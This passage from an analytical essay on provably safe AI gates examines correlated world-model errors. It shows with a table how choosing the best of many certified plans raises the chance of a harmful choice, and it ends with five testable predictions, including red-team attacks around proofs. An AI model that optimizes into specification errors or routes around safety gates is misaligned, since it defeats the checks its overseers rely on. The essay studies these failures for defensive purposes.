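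The independence assumption may be false. If the world model has the wrong braking figure for every road, many of the 10,000 actions will fail for the same reason, and none will fail for that reason if the figure is right. If the chance that the figure is wrong were one in 10,000, the chance of any such failure would stay at one in 10,000 across all the actions. seL4's assumptions are closer to this pattern, which is part of why a kernel can run for years, whereas an agent that keeps meeting new situations is closer to the independent case.

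### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

The calculation so far assumes that an agent runs into errors in the world model only by chance. Suppose instead that an agent has 1,000 plans, all with accepted safety proofs. Ten of them would do harm, but an error in the world model lets their proofs pass and also gives them the ten highest scores. With the same verifier, proofs and error, an agent that picks a plan at random chooses a harmful one 1% of the time, while an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan always does.

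The risk grows quickly with the amount of searching:

| Plans the agent compares before taking the best | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| all 1,000 | 100% |

Choosing the highest-scoring certified plan is more dangerous than choosing one at random if high-scoring plans are more likely to rely on errors in the world model. This is often the case. Suppose a delivery company scores plans by speed, and its world model overestimates how well the car brakes. The fastest certified plans keep the shortest gaps, so their safety depends on the brakes. The agent chooses one of these over slower plans with long gaps, which would be safe even with weak brakes.

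Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate for an AI that optimises strongly, because a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once something optimises against it. They also want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. The same idea could apply to the score, with the company choosing at random among all plans that deliver within an hour. If 500 of the 1,000 plans qualified, including all ten harmful ones, the risk of choosing a harmful one would be 2% instead of 100%. Deliveries would be slower, which a company with competitors may not want to accept.

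### Five predictions

The record is specific enough to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

1. **Few failures will come from the proofs.** At most one in ten harmful actions that gates let through will be due to an error in the proof checker or to proved code that broke its specification. The figure comes from the 29 counted faults, none of which was of this kind: if the true share were one in ten, a fair sample of 29 would contain none only about 5% of the time. Seven or more such cases among the first 30 that independent investigators document would refute the prediction.

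2. **World models will overtake unverified code.** Unverified code accounts for 20 of the 29 faults. For agents that act in physical or social settings, false or incomplete world models and specifications will account for more than half. The prediction fails if unverified code still causes most of the failures there once investigators have documented a few dozen.

3. **More searching will cause more harm behind the same gate.** Researchers could test this now. They would put a known error into a simulator's world model, as Fulton and Platzer did, and compare an agent that takes a random certified plan with one that takes the best of 100. If the rate of harm is no higher for the second agent across a range of realistic errors, the concern about selection is mistaken or at least exaggerated.

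4. **ARIA's red team will get in around the theorems.** Its successful attacks will use unverified code, missing requirements or false assumptions. One reproducible attack would refute this, if every stated assumption held and the attacker still broke the proved property. Outsiders can check the prediction only if ARIA publishes the reports, including which assumptions each team had written down before the attack.

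5. **In open settings, strong guarantees will cost a lot of usefulness.** A gate will either block many actions that would have been harmless or come with a weak guarantee. Fulton and Platzer's monitored car, which never crashed when its model was accurate, usually lost the car in front. A household robot could refute the prediction by completing nearly as many tasks with its gate as without it, under a published limit of one harmful action per million. To support that limit, it would have to complete about three million varied actions without harm.
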